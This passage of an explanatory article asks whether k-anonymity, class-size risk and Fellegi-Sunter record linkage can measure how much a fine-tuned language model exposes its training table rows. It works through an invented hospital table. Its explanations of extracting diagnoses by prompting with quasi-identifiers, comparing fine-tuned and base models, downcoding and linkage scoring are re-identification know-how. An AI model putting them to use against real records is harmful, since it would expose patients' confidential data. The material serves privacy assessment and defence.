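# Can k-anonymity and record-linkage measures quantify how much a language model exposes the table rows it was fine-tuned on?

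## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to expose a row of a table?

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies and other data custodians use to measure and limit what released data reveal about individuals. Research on the problem goes back to the 1960s and dealt first with published tables of totals, then with published files of individual records. Its risk measures are based on how many records in a file look alike, or how many an outsider could link to named people. A large language model is a statistical program that continues text. Organisations now adapt these models to their own work by fine-tuning them, which means training them further, on tables of patients, customers or households. The table stays private, but the model may still output parts of it because it can memorise rows from its training data. Whether the older measures can quantify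 that risk depends first on what counts as exposing a row.

### The rows and their columns

Statisticians call a file with one row per person, household or firm microdata. National statistical institutes once used these files mainly to produce the summaries they published, but the files themselves are now becoming a key output, according to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025). An invented hospital table with eight patients shows the parts of such a file. The row numbers are only labels for discussion.

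| Row | Age | Sex | Area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | F | N1 | asthma |
| 2 | 34 | F | N1 | diabetes |
| 3 | 34 | F | N1 | asthma |
| 4 | 51 | M | N1 | hepatitis |
| 5 | 51 | M | N1 | hepatitis |
| 6 | 67 | F | N2 | asthma |
| 7 | 67 | F | N2 | diabetes |
| 8 | 82 | M | N2 | epilepsy |

The hospital's own copy would also hold names, addresses and patient numbers. These are direct identifiers, which reveal by themselves whose record it is, and a custodian removes them first. Removing them is often not enough, because an intruder may already know a person's age, sex and area. These are quasi-identifiers, which together can single a person out even though each one alone fits many people. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) cites an estimate that five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and sex together identify 87% of the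 population of the United States. Diagnosis is the confidential attribute, the column the intruder wants to learn.

Which of these groups a column belongs to depends on the intruder. Skinner's *Statistical Disclosure Control For Survey Data* describes the intruder as a hypothetical person who has access to the outputs and tries to use them to learn about a respondent. A custodian has to write down what that person might plausibly know. The handbook's chapter *Microdata* uses two scenarios. In one, a nosy neighbour knows a good deal about one or a few people. In the other, someone tries to match a public register of names, ages and addresses against the whole file. A colleague who has seen a man have a seizure at work could use the diagnosis in row 8 to find his record, so for that colleague diagnosis is also a quasi-identifier. *Measuring Risk*, a World Bank guide, warns that any variable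 could serve as a quasi-identifier in practice.

### Identity, attribute and membership

Identity disclosure means learning which person a record belongs to. Suppose a neighbour knows that a certain 82-year-old man living in N2 is a patient in the table. Only row 8 fits, so the neighbour knows which record is his and can see that he has epilepsy.

Attribute disclosure means learning a confidential value about someone, and it does not require finding the person's row. Rows 4 and 5 agree in every column, so an intruder looking for a 51-year-old man from N1 cannot tell which row is his, but still learns that he has hepatitis because both men have it. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that an intruder may also re-identify a record that holds nothing confidential, which is identity disclosure without attribute disclosure.

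Rows 1 to 3 reveal less definite information. An intruder who knows that a particular 34-year-old woman from N1 is in the table learns that she has asthma or diabetes, with asthma twice as likely. *Measuring Risk* puts guesses that released data merely improve in a separate category, inferential disclosure. Disclosure control for microdata generally permits such guesses, because researchers obtain microdata to learn how variables are related. A language model makes guesses of this kind all the time, so distinguishing a good guess from a leaked record is much harder for a model than for a published file.

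Membership disclosure means learning that someone's record was in the data. It is the newest of the three types, and Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez say it has become prominent because guessing membership is quite often the only plausible attack on a machine-learning model whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. How much it matters depends on what the records have in common. For the hospital table, membership reveals that the person visited the hospital. If the hospital had trained a model only on its hepatitis patients, membership would reveal the diagnosis, even if the table had no diagnosis column. *Privacy Concepts*, a teaching page on research data, gives the example of a study of undocumented immigrants, where being in the file is itself sensitive.

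### From a row to a set of weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised collection. This collection typically contains a few hundred to several thousand examples, according to *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Less computationally demanding methods, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones.

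A table has two dimensions and a language model reads text in one, so somebody has to decide how to write each row out. That choice is the encoding format. German, Antebi and colleagues (2025), in *Tab-MIA*, a collection of tables for testing privacy attacks, used six formats. Here is row 8 in three common ones:

| Encoding format | Row 8 as text |
|---|---|
| Comma-separated values, under a header line `age,sex,area,diagnosis` | `82,M,N2,epilepsy` |
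| JSON, a notation common in software | `{"age": 82, "sex": "M", "area": "N2", "diagnosis": "epilepsy"}` |
| Sentences | `Age is 82. Sex is M. Area is N2. Diagnosis is epilepsy.` |

Different text formats for the same row contain identical information, but they vary in length and in how often they repeat the column names. Experiments show that the format affects how much a model appears to have memorised. A training example can also contain more than one row. German and colleagues split their long tables into blocks of twenty rows and used each block as one training example. An attack that recognises such an example identifies the block, but not necessarily a person in it.

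Software called a tokeniser next cuts the string into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word, a few digits or a comma. For each position in the string the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens before it. Training nudges the weights so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities along the string gives the probability of the whole row, as *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) sets out:

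p(row) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given". The arithmetic is simple if we assume that each value is one token, that every comma has probability 1, and that the model matches the frequencies of the hospital table exactly. Age 82 then has probability 1/8, and the rest of row 8 is certain given that age, so the whole row has probability 1/8. For the string "34,F,N1,asthma" the product is 3/8 × 1 × 1 × 2/3, or 1/4, which matches the two of eight rows that contain it. A real model will not match the table exactly, because its earlier training also affects its probabilities and it assigns some probability to rows that no patient has.

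A table's columns have no natural order, but writing a row as text requires one. If diagnosis always comes last, the model is trained to predict diagnosis from age, sex and area, but not to predict those values from diagnosis. GReaT, a widely used method for generating artificial tables, avoids a fixed order by shuffling the columns during fine-tuning. As *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes, a user can then prompt the fine-tuned model with any set of column values and have it complete the rest. An analyst can use this to generate artificial patients over 80, but an intruder can also enter a real person's quasi-identifiers and read the diagnosis the model generates.

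### Why organisations do this

One reason to fine-tune a language model on table rows is prediction. Clinical records mix numbers with doctors' notes, and a language model can read both as a single text, where older systems needed a separate component for each. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) converted three sets of records to text: 21,139 intensive-care admissions, more than 18,000 ambulance records, and the histories of 1,516 kidney transplant recipients at a German centre. They then fine-tuned several openly available models to predict deaths in hospital, the urgency of emergency cases and the failure of transplanted kidneys. On transplants, the best models scored 0.90 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, against 0.89 for the decision-tree system already used in the nephrology department.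 The paper's example prompt for the transplant task lists age, sex, blood group, months since the transplant and number of hospital stays. A physician's note follows, with the exact date on which the patient stopped taking a drug, and few patients can share that combination of details.

In this design, the record is the prompt and the outcome is the answer the model learns to give. If training scores only the answer, the model is not directly trained to produce the patient's age or blood group, whereas a model that generates rows is trained to produce every column.

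Other organisations want to ask questions about a table in ordinary language or get a written summary of it. Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025), in *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, count question answering among the most common and best-studied table tasks. Fine-tuning is one way to do this, but a user can also paste the table into the prompt or have the model write a database query.

Generating synthetic data is the use closest to traditional disclosure control. An organisation fine-tunes a model on real rows, uses it to generate artificial ones, and shares those. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for doing this: to supplement small samples, especially for rare events or under-represented groups, and to let others work with data that regulations prevent the organisation from sharing. Sharing artificial rows is meant to protect privacy because they don't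 correspond to actual people, so a model that copies its training rows undermines that protection.

### What the intruder holds

Intruders differ in their access to the model as well as in what they know about people. The fullest access is to the weights, which anyone can download if the organisation publishes the model. With the weights, an intruder can compute the probability of any string, run any number of prompts, and compare the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from. If "epilepsy" is far more probable after "82,M,N2," in the fine-tuned version, the hospital's data are the likely cause, though one such patient or many could have produced the change. Because this comparison is possible, Du and colleagues regard the ready availability of starting models as a nearly unavoidable risk.

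An intruder without access to the weights may still receive token probabilities, which some services return along with the text. All three attacks that German and colleagues tested use these probabilities. Other services return only text, but an intruder can still choose the prompts and can roughly estimate the larger probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers.

Ward and colleagues study an intruder with less access, who holds a file of synthetic rows but cannot query the model. They call this "no-box" access. The better-known term "black-box" is ambiguous because researchers apply it both to services that return probabilities and to services that return only text. An attack that works on one may be impossible on the other.

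### Why the measures do not carry over directly

Disclosure control for microdata starts with a file that both the custodian and the intruder can read. Anyone who counts the 51-year-old men from N1 in the hospital table gets two every time. A fine-tuned model has weights instead of a list of rows to count, and it produces different text for different prompts. For example, the prompt "82,M,N2," might produce "epilepsy", while a general question about patients in N2 might produce "asthma".

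The field has some experience with systems that answer questions, such as the databases Hundepool and colleagues describe, which accept statistical queries like sums and averages. The custodian of such a database must make sure that a series of answers does not expose an individual. A fine-tuned model is only partly comparable, because the database computes its answers from stored records and the custodian can check each answer against them. A model's answer about an 82-year-old man may come from row 8, from the general medical text it was trained on before fine-tuning, or from a mixture of the two that nobody can easily separate.

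How much of a row a model reveals also depends on how one tries to extract it. In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) trained a small language model on the histories of 1,000 patients, deliberately continuing until memorisation was certain. They then measured how much of tokens 401 to 500 of each history the model could reproduce. For training patients, the share rose towards 100% as the prompt included more of the preceding history, while for other patients it stayed low. Because the training was extreme, the percentages do not transfer to ordinary models, but the dependence on the prompt is a general problem. Stibbe and colleagues add that the result also varies with the length of the passage one tries to recover and with the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. The amount of a record that a model reveals is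 therefore defined only once the prompt, the passage length and this rule are fixed.

Domingo-Ferrer objects that European regulation treats releasing a trained model as if it were comparable to releasing its data, even though an intruder who has only the model must mount an attack to learn anything about the rows. The objection separates two meanings of "expose", the chance that the model reveals a row and the chance that a revealed row identifies someone. A model might readily write "34,F,N1,asthma", which fits two of three women and so identifies neither. It might write "82,M,N2,epilepsy", which identifies one man, only once in a million attempts. It might also write "82,M,N2,diabetes", which is false, and the intruder could not tell this from the text. Disclosure control has long-established ways of estimating whether a revealed row identifies someone, but it has had little need to estimate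 whether a row will be revealed, because a published table shows every row it contains.

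## How does disclosure control measure the risk in a released table?

The simplest way to put a number on whether a published row identifies someone is to count how many rows look alike.

### Counting rows that look alike

A public list of names shows how often quasi-identifiers single people out. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) describes a city's voter list, available for twenty dollars, that gave the names, addresses, birth dates and sex of 54,805 people. Birth date alone was unique for 12% of these voters, birth date and sex for 29%, birth date and five-digit ZIP code for 69%, and birth date and full postal code for 97%. Anyone with a medical file containing those columns could use the list to find many of the patients' names.

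Samarati and Sweeney begin by requiring that every combination of quasi-identifier values in a release match at least k individuals who cannot be told apart. A custodian cannot check this directly, because it would need a copy of every outside list an intruder might hold. Samarati and Sweeney therefore replace it with a condition on the table itself, k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in the table to occur at least k times. Sweeney (2002) says that each record must have at least k − 1 others that match it in the columns an outsider could know.

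Suppose three rows share the same quasi-identifier values and nobody has more than one row. Then three people in the table have those values. Everyone in the table also belongs to the wider population, so an outside list that covers the whole population will contain at least three matching names. If the quasi-identifiers include every column such a list could supply, the intruder cannot use it to tell the three people apart.

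The following count is for the eight-patient hospital table, with age, sex and area as the quasi-identifiers. Here f is the size of a class in the table.

| Age, sex, area | Rows | Class size f | Risk for each row, 1/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, F, N1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 51, M, N1 | 4, 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 67, F, N2 | 6, 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 82, M, N2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest class has one row, so k is 1 and the highest risk is 1. The risks of the rows in any class add up to 1, so the average risk over the eight rows is the number of classes divided by the number of rows, which is 4/8, or 0.5. This average is also the share of patients that an intruder would expect to match to the correct rows by guessing within each class.

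Files with the same k can have very different average risks. A file of a million people has a k of 1 whether only one patient is unique or everyone is, but the average risk might be close to zero in the first case and is 1 in the second.

A custodian who wants a larger k can make values less specific (generalisation) or withhold them (suppression). Samarati and Sweeney arrange the replacements for each column in a fixed order, from more to less specific, so that ZIP code 02139 becomes 02130 and then 02100. They look for a minimal generalisation, which coarsens the data no more than k requires. In the hospital table, the custodian could write the three ages in N2 as "65 or over" and blank out sex in those rows. Rows 6, 7 and 8 would then form a class of three, raising k to 2 and lowering the highest risk to 0.5 and the average to 3/8, or 0.375. However, an analyst could no longer compare older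 men with older women.

*On the Complexity of the k-Anonymization Problem* (Chakaravarthy, Pandit and Sabharwal, 2010) proves that making a table k-anonymous with the fewest suppressed cells is NP-hard even for tables with three columns, so no known method does this quickly for every large table. Custodians therefore use approximate methods, which remove more detail than necessary from some tables.

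The same counts can be used before or after the data are altered. According to *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018), statistical agencies mostly alter a file first, then measure the remaining risk, and repeat if it is too high. Computer scientists prefer to set a condition in advance, such as k-anonymity, which caps the risk of re-identification at 1/k for any data set.

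### Does the intruder know who is in the table?

The figure 1/f applies to an intruder who knows that the target has a row in the table. *De-identification Guidelines for Structured Data* (2016), from Ontario's privacy commissioner, gives the example of parents who know that their teenager took part in a survey. The risk from such an intruder is called prosecutor risk. If the intruder does not know whether the target took part, the risk is called journalist risk and depends on the population.

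Let F be the number of people in the population who share a given set of quasi-identifier values, and let f be the number of them in the table. Each of these F people is in the table with probability f/F. If a person is in the table, an intruder who picks one of the f matching rows has a 1/f chance of picking that person's row. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the intruder a 1/F chance of picking the right row.

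Suppose forty 82-year-old men live in N2. A neighbour who knows that a particular one of them is a patient can identify his row with certainty. Someone who picks one of the forty from a public register and assumes that row 8 is his has a one in forty chance of being right. Since F cannot be smaller than f, journalist risk cannot exceed prosecutor risk, so IPC Ontario's guide uses prosecutor risk throughout to be cautious.

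An agency can create this uncertainty on purpose by publishing only a random sample of its records. If the sampling fraction π, the share of the population that ends up in the file, is 0.1, a group of ten identical people will have exactly one member in the sample with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. That person's row looks unique because the intruder cannot see the other nine people. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer call such doubles statistical twins and conclude that an intruder can never be completely confident in a match. However, respondents lose this protection if they tell a friend that they took part.

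The custodian often does not know F either. In 2002 Skinner and Elliot proposed a way to estimate, from the sample alone, how often an intruder who finds exactly one matching row has found the right person. Their formula comes from a thought experiment in which someone removes a random row from the file, puts it back with probability π, and then searches the file for it. Here π is the chance that any member of the population had of being sampled.

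If the row was unique and went back in, the search finds one match and the match is correct. If the row was half of an identical pair and stayed out, the search finds only its former partner, so there is again one match, but it is wrong. In every other case the search finds nothing or finds several rows. With n₁ unique rows and n₂ pairs, the estimated share of single matches that are correct is

πn₁ / (πn₁ + 2(1 − π)n₂)

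The 2 is there because either member of a pair might have been the row taken out.

The hospital table has one unique row and two pairs. If it were a 10% sample of the population, the estimate would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 2 × 0.9 × 2), or about 0.03. The estimate would be 0.2 for a 50% sample, and 1 if the file held the whole population, because every unique match would then be right. Eight rows are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how much the risk depends on what the intruder knows. Row 8 has a risk of 1 if the intruder knows the man is in the file, while an intruder who doesn't know this and finds a single match in the 10% sample is right about 3% of the time.

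Skinner and Elliot's figure is an average over all the unique rows, which can differ a great deal from one another. A 40-year-old married clerk may be unique in a sample by accident, whereas a 16-year-old widow is probably unusual in the whole country. To separate such rows, statisticians model the population. From how common each value is in the sample, and often each pair of values, they predict λ, the number of people they expect to share a given combination. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of rare things, the chance that a row unique in the sample is also unique in the population is

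e^(−(1 − π)λ)

With a 10% sample, this is practically zero when λ = 40 and about 0.64 when λ = 0.5. But λ matters most for rare combinations, and the sample has the least information about those.

In 2019, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye extended this modelling by fitting a generative model, which can produce artificial people with realistic combinations of attributes, to an incomplete file. They used it to estimate each person's chance of being unique in the full population. By their estimate, fifteen demographic attributes would be enough to single out 99.98% of Americans. To identify those people, an intruder would still need a named source with the same fifteen attributes. If the two sources record spellings or dates differently, the intruder would also need record linkage, which can work with imperfect matches. In 2025, the same researchers modelled how an identification method's accuracy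 falls as the population grows, which makes it possible to forecast its success on a city or country from a small test.

### How small a risk is small enough?

Someone still has to decide what probability is acceptable. Ontario's privacy commissioner gives one of the most explicit official answers, in guidelines that replaced the 2016 version in October 2025. The acceptable risk is 5% if re-identification would seriously invade people's privacy and 9% if the invasion would be slight, according to a summary by the law firm BLG, *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025). BLG notes that the international standard ISO/IEC 27559 has the same range. A custodian chooses a threshold within that range by considering how sensitive and detailed the information is, how many people a successful attack would affect and how badly it could hurt them. The legal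 test remains in Ontario's statutes, but BLG expects an organisation that follows the method and stays under the threshold to satisfy the commissioner.

Each threshold corresponds to a minimum class size. Palisson (2026), in *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l'anonymisation des renseignements personnels*, a critique written in French, quotes the new guide's explanation that 0.09 means at least 11 rows with the same indirect identifiers. Strictly, 0.09 requires 12 rows, because 1/11 is 0.0909. The strictest threshold, 0.05, means at least 20 rows. The 2016 guide was slightly more lenient, with a limit of 0.1, or ten rows, for the least invasive data.

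The guide justifies these values as consistent with earlier data releases in Canada and abroad. Those precedents show what other custodians have been willing to accept, but the justification would be stronger with evidence on how many people in those releases an intruder later identified.

Ontario does not compare the class-size risk with the threshold directly. It multiplies it by the probability that somebody attacks:

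overall risk = probability of an attack × probability of re-identification if attacked

For a public release, the guide sets the probability of an attack at 1. Its 2016 predecessor explains that someone may attack a public file just to show it can be done, and would target the row easiest to re-identify, so the custodian should use the highest risk of any row in the table. If a file goes only to named recipients under contract, the custodian can use the average risk, provided no single row's risk is too high. The 2016 guide mentions two cut-offs for a single row, 0.33 and a looser 0.5.

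To estimate the chance of an attack by a recipient, the custodian considers three events: a deliberate attempt by an insider, accidental recognition of someone the recipient knows, and a data breach. The custodian then uses the highest of the three probabilities. For insiders, the 2016 guide has a grid of probabilities that runs from 0.05, for a recipient with strong security and little motive or skill, to 0.6, for one with weak security and a lot of motive and skill. For accidental recognition, the guide uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the share of the population with the characteristic that the data are about and m is the number of people an average person knows, usually at least 150.

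The overall risk of the coarsened hospital table, which has a highest risk of 0.5 and an average of 0.375, depends heavily on how the table is released. As a public file, it has an overall risk of 0.5 and fails every threshold. Suppose the hospital instead gives it to a research group with medium security and medium motives, for which the grid puts the probability of an insider attack at 0.3. Suppose also that one person in a thousand is a patient of the hospital, which makes the probability of accidental recognition about 0.14. If a breach is less likely than either, the overall risk is 0.3 × 0.375, or about 0.11, which is above both the 9% and 5% thresholds. If the group tightens its security and the table stays the same, the probability of an insider attack drops to 0.1 and accidental recognition becomes the most likely of the three. The overall risk is then about 0.052, which passes at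 9% and narrowly fails at 5%.

Palisson criticizes several parts of this calculation, beginning with the assumption that someone will certainly attack public data. A file on the vaccination status of olive pickers in 1950s Provence is much less tempting than one on cancer among heads of state. Palisson is plainly right that an attack is not equally likely for every file, but a custodian cannot recall a file once it is published, and setting the probability of an attack to 1 gives the result a clear meaning, the chance of success if somebody tries. Palisson also objects that the recognition formula ignores the size of the dataset. This is a real weakness for samples, because a file with two patients would receive the same probability as a file with every patient of the same kind.

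People routinely accept a smaller chance of a serious harm than of a minor one, and a threshold that falls as the harm grows follows the same principle. This makes a further objection less convincing, which is that thresholds can't be compared with class sizes because thresholds reflect the harm after re-identification and class sizes reflect the data's vulnerability before it.

Other rules are cruder or leave more to judgement. The "cell size of five" rule, which IPC Ontario describes as a loosely defined technique, allows a custodian to publish a count only if it covers at least five people. The rule applies to summary tables, so it does not translate directly into a class size for microdata, where five matching rows would mean a risk of 0.2. For reports of clinical trials, the European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) states the standard in words, which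 is that companies should submit documents that pose a low risk. The agency's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) gives risk assessment as the preferred way to achieve this while keeping the data useful.

### What a class size leaves out

A large class hides which row belongs to a person, but not what the rows have in common. Rows 4 and 5 of the hospital table satisfy k-anonymity with k = 2, but they share a diagnosis, so an intruder who narrows a person down to those two rows learns that the person has hepatitis. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer make the same point with salaries, which need only be similar within a class for the intruder to get a good estimate.

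Two extensions of k-anonymity address this. In its simplest form, l-diversity requires every class to contain at least l different values of the confidential attribute. The classes of 34-year-old and 67-year-old women each contain two different diagnoses, but the other two classes contain one each, so the table reaches only l = 1. Counting distinct values is a crude safeguard, because a class with 99 cases of hepatitis and one of asthma also has two values.

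The other extension, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the confidential attribute in every class to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. For diagnoses, one can measure this distance by adding up the amounts by which the class's proportions exceed the table's. Hepatitis makes up a quarter of the hospital table and all of the class with rows 4 and 5, so that class has a distance of 0.75. Row 8, the only case of epilepsy among the eight patients, is alone in its class, which has a distance of 0.875. This is the largest distance of any class, so it is the smallest t the table can meet.

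Both repairs remove information from the table, and t-closeness removes the kind that analysts want. If t were 0, every class would have the same mix of diagnoses, and the table could no longer show that any illness is more common among older patients or in one part of town. Partly for such reasons, custodians often treat the problem separately. According to Palisson, the new Ontario guide concentrates on identity disclosure and explains that methods for attribute and membership disclosure are less developed.

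The calculated risk depends on the choice of quasi-identifiers, and a wrong choice can make it invalid. If the colleague who witnessed a seizure is a realistic intruder, diagnosis belongs on the list, and the hospital table then splits into six classes. The number of unique rows rises from one to four and the average risk from 0.5 to 0.75, although the file is the same. Samarati and Sweeney's proof assumes a correct list, but they concede that pharmacy records, membership lists and other semi-public sources are too numerous for anyone to foresee every link. They look to policies, laws and contracts to cover the cases that a custodian cannot foresee.

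A custodian could also treat every column as a quasi-identifier, which removes the need to guess which ones qualify. But with many columns, nearly every row is unique, and the generalisation needed to form classes may leave little worth analysing.

k-anonymity can also fail to protect a person who appears in two releases. Suppose a 34-year-old woman from N1 attends two hospitals for the same illness, and each publishes a table in which her class has three rows. The diagnoses are asthma, diabetes and asthma in one class, and diabetes, epilepsy and hepatitis in the other. Both tables are 3-anonymous and both classes contain more than one diagnosis, but only diabetes appears in both, so an intruder who knows about the two visits can infer that she has diabetes. A custodian can guard against this by checking each new release against its own earlier ones, but it can't control what another hospital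 publishes.

Differential privacy, a later approach, was designed to account for this sort of outside knowledge. It adds random noise so that the published result depends very little on whether any one person was in the data, and a parameter called ε sets how little. When a custodian makes several releases, the sum of their ε values limits how much the releases together can depend on any one person. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer like that the guarantee makes no assumptions about what else the intruder knows. They do not regard differential privacy as a replacement for k-anonymity, and think each has strengths that the other lacks.

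In 2022 Aloni Cohen published an attack called downcoding, which works even if every column is on the list of quasi-identifiers. It reverses generalisation by exploiting the way software is designed to coarsen the data no more than necessary. Suppose k is 2 and a release contains two rows for men from N1 in the age band "50–51", identical in every other column. If both men had been 50, or both 51, the software could have printed the exact age and still had a class of two. Since it printed the band, one man must be 50 and the other 51, and the intruder has reconstructed both original rows.

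Cohen proved that every method that coarsens values along a fixed hierarchy, and only as far as k requires, is vulnerable to downcoding. The result also covers l-diversity and t-closeness. However, it applies to data distributions that Cohen constructed, and the attacker has to know the distribution. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show how many real tables are vulnerable. A custodian can weaken the attack by coarsening more than necessary, but the table then loses more detail. Cohen also used LinkedIn profiles in a more ordinary attack, which re-identified three students in a real k-anonymised table from the online-course platform edX.

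### What the measures take for granted

These failures occur in tables that meet or nearly meet the conditions for measurement. Those conditions are easy to overlook because a published file of individual records usually meets them.

| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The release is fixed, and everyone who opens it sees the same rows | All the measures, since f has a single value only if the rows do not change with the reader or the question |
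| The custodian knows which columns an intruder might hold | The division into classes, and therefore f, F and k |
| The custodian can count the rows in each class, and each person has one row | f, k, the average risk, and the counts of unique rows and pairs |
| The population has a definite boundary | F, the sampling fraction π, and Skinner and Elliot's estimate |

Samarati and Sweeney's proof assumes one row per person, and Palisson quotes the same assumption from the new Ontario guide. Hospital data often violate it. If the 82-year-old man had visited twice, the table would contain two rows for "82, M, N2", and a program that counts rows would report a class of two and a risk of 0.5, even though both rows were his. A custodian can fix this by counting distinct patients, as long as the file still records which rows belong to the same patient.

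The boundary of the population is partly a matter of choice. Row 8 could belong to any of forty men if the population is everyone living in N2, any of three if it is everyone the hospital treated that year, and only one if it is the patients in the file. Each of these counts is the correct F for some intruder, so a custodian who reports 1/F also has to state which intruder it assumed.

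## How does record linkage turn re-identification into a number?

A class size measures risk only if the released table and the intruder's list record a person in the same way. Suppose the public register dates from before the 82-year-old man's last birthday and gives his age as 81. An intruder who searches the register for an exact match to row 8 will miss him. Class size is also a poor measure when a custodian protects a table by changing values instead of coarsening them. If the hospital added a few random months to every age, almost every row would be unique. Those rows would have a class size of one, the highest possible risk by this measure, even though the change had made them harder to match.

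Record linkage means deciding whether records in two sources refer to the same person, and its methods allow for differences between the records. Statisticians developed them to join files, such as birth and marriage records, for research. A data custodian can use the same methods to simulate an intruder's attack, trying to link released rows to people and reporting how often the links are right.

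### When exact matching fails

*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) gives an example from a United Nations list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war. Two entries have the same date and municipality, but the surname Ramos in one appears as "Rmaos" in the other, probably because software misread a photocopy. The entries could refer to one man or to a father and son. Exact matching can also cause harm. The state of Georgia once required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error or an outdated entry could put a registration on hold.

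One remedy is to match records by a list of rules. *Confidentiality and linked data* (Ritchie and Smith, 2018) describes a US National Cancer Institute procedure that accepts two records as a match if their social security numbers agree and so does one of several combinations of name, birth month and sex. A second round accepts pairs whose numbers differ by one or two digits if enough of the other details agree. Such rules work well for the files they were written for, but they only classify a pair as a match or a non-match, and a measure of risk needs a probability.

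### Adding up the evidence

The standard way to measure re-identification comes from Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). It built on a project that had linked 34,138 births in British Columbia to 114,471 marriages by computer. That project found about 98.3% of the true matches, and 0.7% of its links were wrong.

Their method compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and clerks make typing errors. The other, u, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, which is the chance of a coincidence. Agreement on a field then has the weight

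log₂(m/u)

and disagreement has the weight log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the records match. The following figures for row 8 are invented.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.9 | 1/80 | 6.2 | −3.3 |
| Area | 0.95 | 0.1 | 3.2 | −4.2 |
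| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −5.6 |

Agreement on sex is weak evidence of a match because two strangers agree on it half the time, but disagreement is strong evidence against a match because clerks rarely record sex wrongly. If a man on the register agrees with row 8 on all three fields, the weights total about 10.4 bits, which multiplies the odds of a match by 72 × 9.5 × 1.98, or about 1,354.

A matching entry is still probably not the patient's, because the starting odds are very low. If the register has 10,000 people and exactly one of them is the patient, the odds that any given entry is his are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these odds by 1,354 raises them to about 0.135 to 1, a probability of 12%.

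Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. Of the 9,999 other people, about 9,999 × 1/80 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 6.2, should agree with row 8 on every field by coincidence. The patient's own entry agrees with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.85. So of 7.1 expected full agreements, 0.85 are correct, or 12%.

The probability that a link is correct is closely related to the 1/F of journalist risk. Skinner (2008), in *Assessing Disclosure Risk for Record Linkage*, showed that it equals 1/F if the intruder matches exactly and there are no recording errors. With errors, the numerator becomes the probability that a person's values were recorded correctly, and F becomes the number of people in the population who would be recorded with those values. Linkage therefore extends the class-size measure to data with errors, which reduce the risk.

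Against 10,000 candidates, a link needs about 13.3 bits to be more likely right than wrong. Row 8 is about three bits short, and an unusual value could supply most of them. Fellegi and Sunter point out that agreement on a rare surname should count for more than agreement on a common one, and the same is true of ages. If only one person in 400 is 82, the total rises to 12.7 bits and the probability that the link is right rises to about 40%. If the register instead lists the man's age as 81 and the intruder counts that as a plain disagreement, the total falls to 0.9 bits and the probability to about one in 5,000. An intruder who expects small errors like this can treat "within a year" as a separate outcome with its own m and u.

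Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds to turn the total into a decision. A pair whose total is above the upper threshold is a link, a pair below the lower one is a non-link, and anything in between is a possible link that a clerk has to check. They proved that, for any chosen error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for the clerk.

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields agree or disagree independently of one another, both for true matches and for strangers. Suppose N2 contains a large retirement home. Two strangers who both live in N2 are then unusually likely to be the same age, so the sum overstates the evidence for a match. Binette and Steorts say that the independence assumption usually fails. They describe a 2019 comparison in which allowing for the dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, as age, sex and area do, but made little difference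 when the fields distinguished people well.

The intruder also has to estimate m and u without knowing any true matches. Statistical methods can do this from the two files alone, but Skinner notes that they have worked best with names and addresses and less well where the scores of matches and non-matches overlap, as they may in social surveys. An intruder's estimate of 12% could therefore be much too high or too low.

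Comparing every pair is also slow. Two files of 100,000 records make ten billion pairs, so linkers usually compare only records that share some value, such as the area, which is called blocking. Ritchie and Smith warn that blocking can hide true matches because blocking on family name, for example, will miss people who changed theirs on marriage.

### Counting the nearest records

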